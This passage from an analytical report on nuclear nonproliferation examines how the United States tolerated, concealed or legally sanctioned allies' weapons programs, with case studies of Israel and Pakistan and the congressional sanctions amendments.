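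If Kaplow is right, some apparent favouritism is a judgment about risk. But the two are hard to separate. The superpowers pressed other states to join the NPT, so a state's good nonproliferation record may partly reflect its closeness to the United States or the Soviet Union. States can also receive lenient treatment without a good record, as Pakistan did while outside the NPT.

### The dispute over friendly proliferation

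In the argument for toleration, a partner's bomb is a harm that the enforcer puts up with. Some American analysts think instead that Washington could permit certain allies to acquire nuclear weapons, or even help them, an idea they call friendly proliferation. In their view, such weapons could be useful, so the harm is small or even negative and there is little reason to punish the partner.

The case for limited proliferation is older than the NPT. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attacked it in *Foreign Affairs* in 1965. As Dalton recounts, Foster thought it rested on two premises that were "both implausible and inconsistent": that the United States could control which countries got the bomb, and that it could stay out of any conflict in which nuclear weapons mattered, despite its commitments around the world. According to Chevreuil's *Friendly Proliferation*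 (2026), Foster also raised a paradox: Washington has influence over its allies partly because they need its protection, and an ally with its own bomb needs that protection less.

The debate returned in the 2010s, mainly over how to defend Asia. David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, a research institute, argued that Washington could neither manage nor quietly tolerate nuclear weapons in Japan or South Korea. Elbridge Colby, then also at a think tank, replied that the balance of power against China must sometimes take priority over nonproliferation. When Colby became the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in the second Trump administration, he said the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe. It is unclear whether he had changed his mind or was stating government policy.

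Supporters of friendly proliferation say nuclear-armed allies could defend themselves, which would reduce the burden on American forces and let them concentrate on China. Some also expect an adversary to be more cautious if several governments could each order a nuclear strike against it.

Dalton, closely following Foster, replies that a nuclear-armed Japan would still expect American help if it fought China over disputed territory. China would expect the United States to intervene, and would plan strikes on American forces in the region even if Washington meant to stay out. Nuclear-armed allies can also start conflicts that Washington opposes. Britain already had nuclear weapons when it invaded Egypt with France and Israel in 1956. The Soviet Union responded with a nuclear threat, and the United States had to use economic pressure to make its allies withdraw.

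Dalton also doubts that Washington could choose who gets the bomb. If it tolerated a German bomb, Poland might want one too, and China and Russia might help their own friends. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts the same response from a rival, which gives Foster's argument about selective control some theoretical support.

One problem for this argument is that Washington came to accept nuclear weapons in Israel, India and Pakistan, and the nonproliferation system survived. Dalton acknowledges this, and thinks it is probably because the exceptions mostly concerned states outside the NPT. No great power had given up on nonproliferation as a general principle. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Poland are all NPT members, so American approval of a bomb in one of them would be a much larger break. The distinction is reasonable but untested, because no NPT member has built a bomb with Washington's approval.

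Between December 2025 and March 2026, Chevreuil interviewed 42 people at think tanks, universities and national laboratories to find out how American experts view friendly proliferation. Twenty-one described the outlook in their circles as negative, 15 as trending positive or mixed, and 4 as explicitly positive. The other 2 said their circles did not discuss it.

These figures are a rough guide to expert opinion. Chevreuil describes the opponents as a majority, but 21 of 42 is exactly half. The question was about the interviewees' circles, so the answers may not match their own views. The middle group includes both people who merely found the idea easier to discuss and people who thought such proliferation inevitable. Of the 42 interviewees, 30 specialised in nonproliferation and deterrence. Chevreuil found nuclear specialists more opposed than experts on grand strategy or particular regions,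 so a sample with fewer of them would probably have been more favourable. Chevreuil does not claim the sample is statistically representative. Dalton was both an interviewee and a reviewer of the report, so the two works are not fully independent.

The interviewees were more doubtful that friendly proliferation would become official policy. Thirty thought this unlikely, and five thought it would or could happen, four of them only under certain conditions. The remaining seven expected what some called "silent acquiescence", in which Washington would neither help an ally build a bomb nor try hard to stop it. Such toleration would require no change in declared policy. Four interviewees thought an ally that really wanted the bomb should not raise the subject with Washington. They reasoned that Washington would probably refuse permission but would have to tolerate a finished weapon.

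## Keeping a partner's program out of public view

An enforcer that does not punish a partner for a nuclear weapons program still has to decide what to tell other governments. It can keep quiet about the program and ask the partner to do the same. This goes further than tolerating the program, because the enforcer helps keep other governments uncertain about it. The partner also has to avoid nuclear tests and open nuclear threats. Israel is the best-documented case.

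### American visits to Dimona

In the early 1960s, Israel was building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and President Kennedy feared that Israel would use it to make nuclear weapons. American scientists toured the site in 1961 and 1962, but the Israelis stage-managed the tours, which raised suspicions in Washington, according to Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*.

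In April 1963 the American ambassador asked for full-access visits to Israel's reactor every six months. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion offered one a year, according to a State Department memo to the White House (Brubeck 1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*). With annual visits, Israel might have irradiated a batch of fuel and removed it before the next one, because a reactor making plutonium for weapons needs its fuel changed fairly often.

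Kennedy pressed harder in July, just after Levi Eshkol succeeded Ben-Gurion. He warned Eshkol that American support "could be seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get "reliable information" about Israel's nuclear work. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* calls this warning in effect an ultimatum, and notes that Israel had broken no international law or agreement. The public in both countries knew nothing of the dispute.

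Eshkol also asked Washington not to pass the findings to President Nasser of Egypt. According to *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, Kennedy agreed, but argued that calming the fears of Israel's neighbours might stop them from seeking nuclear weapons themselves. This argument for sharing the findings worked only if the visitors found nothing alarming.

The visits could show only what was happening in the parts of the site that Israel opened on the day of the visit, so they could not rule out work elsewhere or establish what Israel meant to do with its plutonium. During the inspections of 1964 and 1965, most officials in the Johnson administration wrongly believed that Israel had no plans to produce plutonium for weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception*. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, was one exception. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard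 professor, was also skeptical, and told the embassy in January 1965 that he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project.

### The debate over the Phantom jets

From 1965 Israel repeatedly promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to find out what this meant while negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Rabin's personal view was that a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing them or publicly acknowledging them. By that definition, Israel could keep a finished bomb in storage without breaking its promise. Warnke thought that having all the physical parts of a weapon was enough to count as introducing it. President Johnson told Warnke to back off, and in the final letters each government reserved its own interpretation.

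Burr and Cohen (2014) used declassified records to reconstruct the Nixon administration's next steps. In February 1969 Warnke urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to press Israel hard. Kissinger, by now Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a formal study in April but excluded the government's arms control agency from it. The State and Defense Departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop its weapons program. State wanted to try persuasion first and get tougher if that failed, while Defense wanted to be tough from the start. In July Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" that left American security in Israeli hands.

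Kissinger argued for secrecy in the *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), dated 19 July. He wrote that Washington would rather Israel had no nuclear weapons, but that it could not control the Israeli program and "may not want to try". It might only be able to persuade Israel to keep its weapons secret. He argued that this would be enough, because an Israeli bomb would have international consequences only when it became public. According to The Washington Times (2009), he feared that one consequence would be a Soviet nuclear guarantee to the Arab states.

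The memo also gives two arguments against silence. Silence would mean accepting "complicity" in Israel's nuclear weapons, which the United States would find hard to defend while professing to oppose proliferation. Israel could also reveal its weapons "indirectly but unmistakably" without breaking any pledge. Burr and Cohen could not establish whether Nixon ever saw the memo.

At the end of July, Packard and Elliot Richardson of the State Department met Rabin. Richardson asked for an assurance that "non-introduction" meant non-possession, but he had no threat to back up the request. Secretary of State William Rogers did not want to make an explicit threat, and Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantom sale as leverage. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* reported that cancelling the sale would have been politically disastrous at home. Washington therefore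 had leverage over Israel, but Nixon chose not to use it, and nobody can know whether it would have worked.

On 26 September 1969 Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. No known record in either country's national archives shows what they agreed, so historians have inferred it from papers written before and after. Kissinger later reminded Nixon in a memo that the president had told Meir his main concern was for Israel to make no "visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and not to test them. What Nixon promised in return is less certain. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* cites a historian's view that he "probably" agreed to stop pressing Israel to give up its program and join the NPT.

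It is also unclear how much Washington knew. Carnegie and Carson write that by 1969 the United States had determined that Israel possessed a weapon, but Kissinger wrote in his July memo only that Israel "may already" have one. The intelligence reports that would settle this were still classified when Burr and Cohen wrote.

### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a flash over the South Atlantic. If the flash came from an Israeli nuclear test, Israel had broken its understanding with Nixon not to test.

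The evidence is mixed. The signal had some unusual features, and the satellite was more than two years past its design lifetime. The National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) also recounts that air sampling flights found nothing, that seismic records were no help and that a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. Even if the flash was a nuclear test, no hard evidence linked it to Israel, South Africa or anyone else. In *Flash from the past*, Weiss (2015) nonetheless finds the circumstantial and scientific evidence for a test compelling and thinks Israel and South Africa probably carried it out together, though he acknowledges that many relevant records are still classified.

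### Why an enforcer might hide a violation

Kissinger argued for silence because of how he expected other governments to react to an Israeli bomb. Carnegie and Carson developed a general theory of when an enforcer has reason to hide a violation because of how other governments might react.

They suggest two ways exposure can lead other states to abandon the rules. In the threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour or enemy is building a weapon and builds its own in self-defence. The pessimism mechanism applies when a state learns that cheating is more common than it thought and concludes that its own reputation would suffer less if it cheated too. Kaplow's finding that NPT members are more likely to seek weapons when the treaty's record is worsening fits the pessimism mechanism, although he counted actual violators rather than publicly known ones.

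Carnegie and Carson's game has an enforcer, a potential violator and a bystander that might copy the violator. The potential violator, whose desire for the weapon is set at random, first chooses whether to break the rules. Only the enforcer can see that choice. If there is a violation, the enforcer learns how severely it could punish the violator, and either publishes or hides its evidence. An exposed violator can give up its program and be forgiven, or continue and be punished. Finally, the bystander decides whether to arm.

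Let b be the benefit the bystander gets from having the weapon, d the extra security it gains by matching an armed violator, and c the value it places on each state that complies, including itself. If the violator is innocent, the bystander gets 2c by complying and c + b by arming. If the violator is guilty, the bystander gets c by complying and d + b by arming. The interesting case is therefore:

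b < c < b + d

This means that the bystander will arm if it knows the violator has armed, but not otherwise.

Suppose an enforcer faces one violator and one bystander, and values each state's compliance at 10. Hiding the violation keeps the bystander in compliance, but is worth only 9 because the secret may come out. If the violator would give way once exposed, publicity is worth 20, since both states end up complying. If the violator would continue regardless and the bystander would then arm too, publicity is worth 0, so hiding is better. But if the bystander would never arm, publicity is worth 10 and hiding is still worth only 9. The enforcer should therefore hide a violation only when it cannot reverse the violation and exposure would lead others to follow.

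The bystander knows that the enforcer may be hiding something. If g is the probability that the violator is guilty when the enforcer is silent, the bystander will comply only if:

gd < c − b

With b = 6, c = 10 and d = 8, the bystander complies as long as g, the chance that the enforcer's silence hides a violation, is below 50 percent. Suppose that 40 percent of potential violators want the weapon badly enough to break the rules, and that the enforcer can make half of these give way. Out of 100 cases, 60 are innocent and 20 are violations that the enforcer hides. The chance that silence hides a violation is then 20 in 80, or 25 percent, so the bystander complies. If 70 percent want the weapon that badly and half still give way, 30 cases are innocent and 35 are hidden violations. The chance rises to 54 percent, and the bystander arms even though the enforcer has told it nothing.

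In the appendix to their article, Carnegie and Carson consider what would happen if the game continued and the bystander gradually picked up information from other sources. The bystander would eventually stop trusting the enforcer's silence, and hiding violations would no longer work. An international body required to report every violation it found would keep the bystander's trust but lead to more proliferation in the short term.

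Carnegie and Carson's model formalises only one part of their theory, the threat mechanism. They assume that each additional complying state adds the same amount to a state's payoff. They acknowledge in their appendix that this rules out any effect of the rate of cheating on a state's willingness to comply, which is the core of the pessimism mechanism.

The model also assumes that the enforcer cares only about compliance and gains nothing from the violator's friendship. It therefore shows how silence could protect the rules, but not that a real government kept quiet for that reason.

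### The thirteen cases

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson looked at secret nuclear weapons programs that were active after 1968, including those of states outside the NPT. They used declassified American records to judge whether officials expected each violator to give in and whether they feared that others would follow its example. Their results match the theory in all thirteen cases.

| Did Washington expect the violator to give way? | Was there a high risk that others would follow? | What Washington did | Cases |
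|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Publicised | Algeria, Iraq after 1990, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan |
| No | No | Publicised | Argentina, Brazil |
| No | Yes | Hid | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

A perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the categories are broad. Carnegie and Carson count a program as publicised if Washington told other governments about it in private or authorised a leak. South Korea's program in the 1970s is in this group, although American officials avoided criticising their ally openly. India is in the hidden group even though its 1974 test was public knowledge. Washington hid its view that India would go on to build weapons, and the State Department told its embassy to take a "low-key" tone with reporters.

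The judgment that a program was irreversible is also open to question. Carnegie and Carson rely on what officials believed, but officials who do not want to confront a partner have a motive to believe that confrontation would fail. In Israel's case, Warnke and Packard thought pressure was worth trying, and Kissinger did not clearly separate in his memo what Washington could not do from what it might not want to do.

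Carnegie and Carson consider the simpler explanation that Washington hid its allies' programs and exposed its enemies', but reject it partly because neither Iraq nor India was an American ally. India is a good counterexample, since its relations with Washington were poor in the early 1970s. Iraq is a weaker one, because Washington gave it intelligence and credit during its war with Iran in the 1980s, which effectively made it a strategic partner. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence for Carnegie and Carson's theory, because Washington shared what it knew about their programs even though both were valuable partners.

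### Bargains over undeclared weapons

Keeping a program quiet can also be a way to limit it after the enforcer has failed to stop it. In *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) used declassified documents and interviews to study American policy towards Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. They argue that Washington tried to prevent all three from getting the bomb and, when this failed, made deals to stop them from testing, declaring or assembling weapons, or passing nuclear material to others.

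These deals were often informal and limited. In May 1981, South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, assured President Reagan that his country would not conduct a nuclear test without telling Washington first, as Rabinowitz reports in *Advance Warning* from an interview with Botha. The assurance did not rule out a test, but notice would have given Washington time to object.

The bargains may have done some good. Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald, credits American pressure with helping keep South Africa from revealing its weapons until it had decided to give them up. He thinks it may also have helped keep Israel's weapons undeclared. A state that has never tested also has less proof that its weapons work, and its neighbours face less public pressure to respond.

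Two critics question whether Washington did all it could. Julia Macdonald suspects that it would have gone further if the three states had been less important, for example by making the Phantom sale conditional on Israel's signing the NPT. Cavanna argues that American leaders put nonproliferation in India and Pakistan second whenever it conflicted with other strategic goals. Both criticisms are compatible with Rabinowitz and Miller's evidence, because a government can refuse to make large sacrifices to stop a partner from getting the bomb and still work hard to limit the damage afterwards.

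### Protecting the rules or protecting the partner

Defenders of silence say it protects the nonproliferation system by giving other states less reason to arm. Critics say it protects only the partner. Washington would keep quiet about Israel under either explanation, so its silence there is not evidence for one over the other.

Secret records partly support the defenders, because officials had little reason to invent noble motives in documents the public would not see. A State Department planning memo warned that a known Israeli bomb would make other capable countries more likely to choose nuclear weapons and less likely to sign the NPT. A 1975 CIA analysis argued that if new nuclear powers kept their status ambiguous, other countries would be reacting only to a suspicion. But the records also show that Nixon was reluctant to use the jets as leverage and that doing so would likely have caused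 political damage. Washington seems to have wanted both to limit proliferation and to avoid that damage, and the documents do not show which it would have chosen if the two aims had conflicted.

Cases in which protecting the rules conflicts with protecting the partner would be better evidence. When an enforcer cannot stop a partner's program and no other state is likely to copy it, the enforcer would expose the program to protect the rules but stay silent to protect the partner. Brazil is the closest case, and Washington publicised its program, though Brazil mattered less to American strategy than Israel did. Silence about an adversary's program would also count against the critics, and Washington at first raised the Soviet biological weapons program with Moscow in private.

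The timing of a policy change could also help show why a government kept silent. If silence is meant to protect the rules, it should continue for as long as exposure would lead others to arm, even after the partner stops being useful. American aid to Pakistan ended in 1990, soon after the Soviet army left Afghanistan, which suggests that the silence was meant to protect a useful partnership, although cutting off aid is not quite the same as publishing intelligence.

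Another test is whether silence influenced the governments it was supposed to restrain. Nasser publicly warned of a future Israeli arsenal in 1960, and The New York Times reported on Israel's weapons in 1970. Kissinger would answer that suspicion is less provocative than established fact, and that confirmation might have made it harder for Moscow to refuse the Arab states a nuclear guarantee. Egyptian or Soviet records showing that leaders held back because Israel had not declared its weapons would support him. If the records instead showed that leaders already assumed Israel had the bomb and acted for other reasons, that would suggest the silence mainly spared Washington and Israel embarrassment. Iraq and Libya later started secret weapons programs anyway, although they might have started sooner, or more states might have done the same, if Israel had announced its arsenal.

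Historians could also study how seriously Washington enforced the bargain's ban on testing. If the ban was meant to protect the nonproliferation system, American officials should have wanted to know whether Israel caused the 1979 flash. Records that are still classified may show whether they investigated or preferred to leave the question open.

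## Penalties required by law and the waivers that lift them

A president who learns that a partner is building a nuclear bomb will often see good reasons not to punish it. The partner knows this, so it has little reason to believe a threat to cut off aid. Legislatures try to make the threat credible by writing the penalty into law, so that a violation triggers it whatever the president prefers. The US Congress passed four such laws between 1976 and 1985: the Symington, Glenn, Solarz and Pressler amendments. The United States has applied all four to Pakistan.

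Such a law adds W, the president's loss from avoiding the penalty, to the earlier inequality. Toleration is then the better choice only when pH + W < qV. In the invented example, the expected benefit of punishment was 30 and the expected loss was 60, so W would have to exceed 30 before the president preferred to punish. If he can waive the penalty just by signing a statement, W is small and the partner can expect leniency. If he needs a new act of Congress, W may be large, and the threat is more credible. But if the partner goes ahead anyway, the president has to punish a state whose help he needs.

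### The four amendments

The table gives the current terms, which for Symington and Glenn date mostly from a 1994 rewrite. In the U.S. Code, the Symington amendment is under *Nuclear enrichment transfers*, Glenn and Solarz are under *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, and Pressler is under *Assistance to Pakistan*.

| Amendment | Trigger | What stops | Who can lift the penalty |
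|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | A country supplies or receives enrichment equipment, materials or technology, unless the recipient has put all its nuclear fuel and facilities under safeguards and both sides have agreed to multilateral management where available | Economic and military aid, military training, military credits and guarantees | The President, if he certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests and that he has "reliable assurances" that the country will not develop nuclear weapons or help others do so |
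| Glenn (1977) | A non-nuclear-weapon state receives or detonates a nuclear device, or seeks and receives important design information or components; any country supplies such a state with these things | Aid, arms sales and licences, military financing, government credit, US bank loans to the government and certain exports; Washington must also oppose loans from international lenders. Food and humanitarian aid are exempt | For a device or a test, the President, but only after Congress authorises it. For design information or components, the President alone |
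| Solarz (1985) | A non-nuclear-weapon state, or someone acting for it, illegally exports or tries to export from the United States goods that would contribute significantly to making a nuclear device, and the President determines that this was their purpose | The same aid as Symington | The President, if he certifies that a cut-off would seriously prejudice US nonproliferation goals or otherwise jeopardise "the common defense and security" |
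| Pressler (1985) | The President does not certify, for that fiscal year, that Pakistan has no nuclear explosive device and that US aid will significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | At first most economic and military aid to Pakistan; since 1996 only military aid and arms transfers | Nobody, until Congress authorised a presidential waiver in the late 1990s |

These laws use the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so India, Israel and Pakistan count as non-nuclear. Congress has 30 days to block a Symington or Solarz waiver by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution.

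Under Symington, Glenn and Solarz, aid continues until the President determines that a violation has occurred, so he can protect a partner by putting off the decision. Under Pressler, aid stops unless he certifies every year that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear device. He could truthfully certify this even if Pakistan had enriched uranium to weapons grade and bought bomb components.

### The first cut-off and the first waiver

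The Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 under the Symington amendment after discovering an enrichment plant at Kahuta. A.Q. Khan had obtained the centrifuge technology through espionage in Europe. *Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019) recounts how Washington had worked with the Dutch, British and West German governments since 1960 to keep that technology secret.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Washington wanted Pakistan's help. Symington's own waiver was a poor fit because it required reliable assurances that Pakistan would not develop nuclear weapons. In 1981 Congress gave President Reagan a separate waiver for Pakistan, valid until September 1987. It required him only to determine that aid was in the national interest. The $3.2 billion aid package followed. Congress attached some conditions, including an end to aid if Pakistan tested a weapon,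 and later extended the waiver several times.

Reagan's officials soon had evidence of a weapons program. In mid-1982, Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in secret. Zia was courteous and relaxed, and said he knew nothing of any weapons development but would ask his subordinates. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Walters reported that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". In 1983, State Department analysts concluded that China was helping Pakistan produce fissile material and possibly design weapons (National Security Archive, 2004).

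Reagan also gave Zia a set of "red lines", activities that would put American aid at risk. The first covered reprocessing, assembling or testing a device, and passing sensitive technology to others. In 1984 the administration added enrichment above five percent, but officials disagreed over what to threaten. The Pentagon wanted to warn of "the gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid, because vaguer wording might lead Zia to expect aid even if he began to stockpile weapons. In his letter of 12 September, as Burr recounts, Reagan told Zia that higher enrichment would have "the same significance" as the other activities but did not mention ending aid. In his reply, Zia denied any intention to build a bomb and ignored the five percent limit.

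### The Pervez case

In July 1987, American authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy a very strong steel used in centrifuges, as well as beryllium, a metal used in the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction. He also tried to bribe a customs official to get an export licence. He was buying for a Pakistani firm that American officials already believed worked for Khan's network, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

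Congress wrote the Solarz amendment for cases like this, and Norman Wulf, an official in Adelman's agency, thought the facts met each of its conditions. State Department lawyers wanted more evidence and asked whether the President could wait for the criminal trial to finish. Representative Stephen Solarz replied that Congress had meant the President to act as soon as he believed, on a preponderance of the evidence, that the illegal conduct had occurred. Adelman worried that the lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law.

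In August, Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that the United States had information that Kahuta was enriching uranium above 90 percent, far over the agreed limit. Zia laughed this off and said Washington "will have to accept my word". By November, Secretary of State Shultz was recommending that Reagan certify that Pakistan had no bomb. Adelman wanted to delay certification until January. He also wanted Reagan to invoke the Solarz amendment but delay the decision on a waiver, so that Pakistan would have a reason to stop enriching and smuggling.

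On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, and the same day Reagan told Congress he had concluded that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device". Twelve days later, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the smuggling network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". On 15 January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment but waived the aid cut-off it required, arguing that a cut-off would harm American strategic interests and probably not stop the nuclear program. According to a Dawn article on the former CIA analyst Richard Barlow, this is the only time a president has triggered the amendment.

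Representative James Leach had predicted this outcome in July. He thought the Solarz amendment put an administration under so much pressure that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he suggested a partial aid cut instead. His point applies to automatic penalties in general. If the partner expects a waiver, a lighter penalty that the president would actually impose could deter it more than a heavy one.

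### From certification to cut-off

The annual certificates may have been accurate, but they left out most of what officials knew, including the enrichment to over 90 percent. The second half of the certificate, that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of a Pakistani bomb, was a forecast that was hard to disprove. The narrow test also gave Pakistan a reason to stop just short of an assembled device. Senator John Glenn had told Pakistani officials in 1984 that they were doing what Israel had done, developing weapons but "stopping short of testing".

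Reagan certified again in November 1988, which allowed $621 million in aid for fiscal year 1990, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Bush Should Tell Pakistan's Bhutto*. President George H. W. Bush signed his own certificate on 5 October 1989 (Bush 1989, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). In March 1990 he renewed the Symington waiver for another year.

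In October 1990, however, Bush concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb and did not certify, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The Symington waiver could not preserve the aid, because the Pressler amendment then had no waiver of its own. New intelligence may have influenced the decision, along with Pakistan's lower value after the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The withdrawal alone may not explain it, since Bush had still certified about eight months after the last Soviet troops left.

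Pressler (1995) told the Senate that 28 F-16 fighter jets Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered almost five years after the cut-off. Pakistan's contracts also required it to pay for storing the equipment it could not collect. In 1996, Congress allowed the President to cancel that charge.

Once the President could no longer certify, American officials could tell Pakistan that the law left them no choice. After the 1991 Gulf War, senior American official Reginald Bartholomew told Pakistani officials that the President could not sign a certificate while Pakistan still had nuclear cores, the explosive centres of its bombs. The Pakistanis said they had stopped making highly enriched uranium but could not destroy the cores for domestic political reasons, according to a summary of a British file in NonPro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023). In February 1992, Pakistan's foreign secretary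 publicly admitted that his country could build a bomb and said it had frozen the program. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Pakistan froze the program partly to regain American aid, and that it would not roll back its capability unless India did the same.

If Pakistan froze production, the law achieved what years of warnings had not. But outsiders could not easily verify the freeze, and Pakistan kept what it had already built. When a penalty applies only once a state has a bomb, regaining aid is also difficult, because the state has to destroy the bomb first.

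### Sanctions after the 1998 tests

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998, just over two weeks after India. President Clinton imposed Glenn sanctions on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000). The President cannot waive these sanctions on his own after a test, but Congress began to loosen them within about six weeks.

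On 14 July, Congress exempted government credit for food purchases, which also protected sales by American farmers. In October it let the President waive some of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton did so on 1 December. An October 1999 law allowed him to waive all the Symington, Glenn, Solarz and Pressler penalties for India and Pakistan indefinitely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, the authority also covered a related restriction on export credit. To waive the bans on arms sales, military financing and certain exports, he also had to find that keeping them would not serve national security. A country's waiver would end if it tested again.

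On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush used these powers to issue a new waiver for India and Pakistan. As in 1981, Pakistan escaped the penalties because Washington needed its help with a war in Afghanistan, and its nuclear program continued. In 2008 Congress also let the President waive some Glenn sanctions on an adversary, North Korea, so that the United States could help pay to dismantle its nuclear program.

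### What the aid bought

The main defence of the Reagan policy is that aid kept Pakistan in the war against the Soviet Union. At a 1986 meeting in Pakistan, Australian and British diplomats suggested that Pakistan might seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if the aid stopped. In 1987 the State Department thought a cut-off would weaken Reagan at a critical stage in talks on Afghanistan. The Soviet army later left, but this does not show how much Pakistan would have done without the aid.

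Reagan's officials also argued that aid restrained the nuclear program, because Pakistan would have less need for a bomb if it could buy enough conventional weapons to feel safe. Pakistan did not test while it was receiving aid, which supports this argument. But it also did not test for eight years after the cut-off, and when it did, India had just tested. Pakistan may also have held back for fear of provoking India or leaving itself open to an Indian attack. The aid did not keep Pakistan within the clear limit that American officials had set on enrichment.

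A harsher policy might have failed too. Pakistan lost American aid in 1979 and continued its program. But officials had suggested several options between full aid and none. Adelman proposed waiving the Solarz amendment only if Pakistan stopped smuggling and accepted a verifiable limit on enrichment. Wulf wanted to withhold certain military equipment, such as radar planes, until Pakistan reduced enrichment. Shirin Tahir-Kheli, a White House official, wanted to leave it to Pakistan to save the relationship by offering reliable assurances. Reagan accepted a promise of tighter rules on procurement and kept the aid flowing. The best criticism of his policy is that he gave up the leverage of the waiver without getting a verifiable limit in return.

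The harm from leniency extended beyond Pakistan's own bomb. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and supplied Libya with a bomb design. In 2004 Khan went on Pakistani television and took responsibility for the sales. The network made its offer to Iran in 1987, the year of the Pervez arrest. In January 1988, the White House justified continued aid partly by stating that Pakistan "continues to honor" crucial nonproliferation criteria. The National Security Archive reads this as an indirect reference to Reagan's red lines. If that reading is right, the claim was wrong about enrichment, as Armacost's talk with Zia shows, and the offer to Iran suggests that it was also wrong about passing on technology. The Archive's documents do not show whether American officials knew about the offer.

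Khan's smuggling network had grown for years under official Pakistani protection, and there was a strong legal case for acting against it in 1987. If the United States had made aid depend on closing the network then, some of Khan's later sales might have been harder, though nobody can say how much difference this would have made. American aid is not to blame for all of the sales, since most of the dealings with Libya and North Korea came after 1990, when the Pressler amendment had already stopped the aid and Washington had less left to withhold.

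### If a treaty ally sought the bomb

Pakistan was vulnerable to these laws because it received so much aid. In *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, Highsmith (2023) considers how the same laws would affect a treaty ally or other close partner today. Highsmith worked on nonproliferation law at the State Department for 28 years, including on the 1998 sanctions. He notes that most allies receive no economic or military aid, so a cutoff would hardly affect them. In such cases, he writes, the President often "deems" the sanctions to apply without making a formal determination.

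A less famous provision of the Arms Export Control Act could hurt an ally much more. It bans the US government from selling or leasing arms to a country that has materially breached its nonproliferation commitments to the United States, and the President cannot waive it. What else would happen depends on how the ally went about getting a bomb:

- **Leaving the NPT.** The ally could withdraw lawfully, which would also end its safeguards agreement. But if it had a 123 agreement, which US law requires before significant civilian nuclear exports, it would still owe the United States full safeguards. Ending them would trigger the arms ban even if the ally never began weapons work. Nuclear exports, export credit and any foreign aid would stop too, unless the President waived those penalties.
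- **Building a bomb inside the NPT.** The same penalties would apply once the ally removed nuclear material from safeguards. Enriching uranium to weapons grade under inspection would not in itself break its safeguards agreement, though other governments would almost certainly see it as preparation for a bomb. Importing enrichment or reprocessing technology could separately trigger the aid bans.
- **Testing or receiving a weapon.** The Glenn sanctions would come on top of the others. They would also stop arms exports by private companies, which the Arms Export Control Act provision leaves alone, and cut off government credit and American bank loans to the ally's government.

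Highsmith writes that the President may not simply decline to apply these laws when reliable information shows a violation. In the Pervez case, officials argued for months over how much evidence they needed and when the President had to act, which suggests that this duty is weaker in practice. A president could probably delay a finding that an ally had secretly moved nuclear material, but would find it much harder to ignore a nuclear test or a withdrawal from the NPT.

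Congress has not softened these rules in any major way since Highsmith wrote. It last amended the Symington, Glenn and Solarz provisions in 2014, according to copies of the U.S. Code from November 2025, and changed only who in Congress receives a certification. The Pressler amendment was still in the Code in September 2025. The Glenn ban on certain exports may now be harder to use because it relies on a section of law that Congress repealed in 2018. An administration would probably have to base the ban on newer export-control powers.

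A president would therefore need Congress to act to spare an ally the arms ban or the sanctions for a nuclear test. After a test, the Glenn amendment lets the president delay the sanctions for up to 30 days of congressional session while the Senate considers, under special rules, a resolution authorising a waiver. Congress acted quickly for India and Pakistan in 1998, but Highsmith warns that it might refuse next time, take much longer or grant only partial relief. It could, for example, allow the supplies an ally needs to keep its forces ready but still block modern aircraft. Even quick relief might not undo the economic damage. India and Pakistan both lost foreign investment, and the effects lasted well after the sanctions ended.

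## Changing the rules to fit a partner

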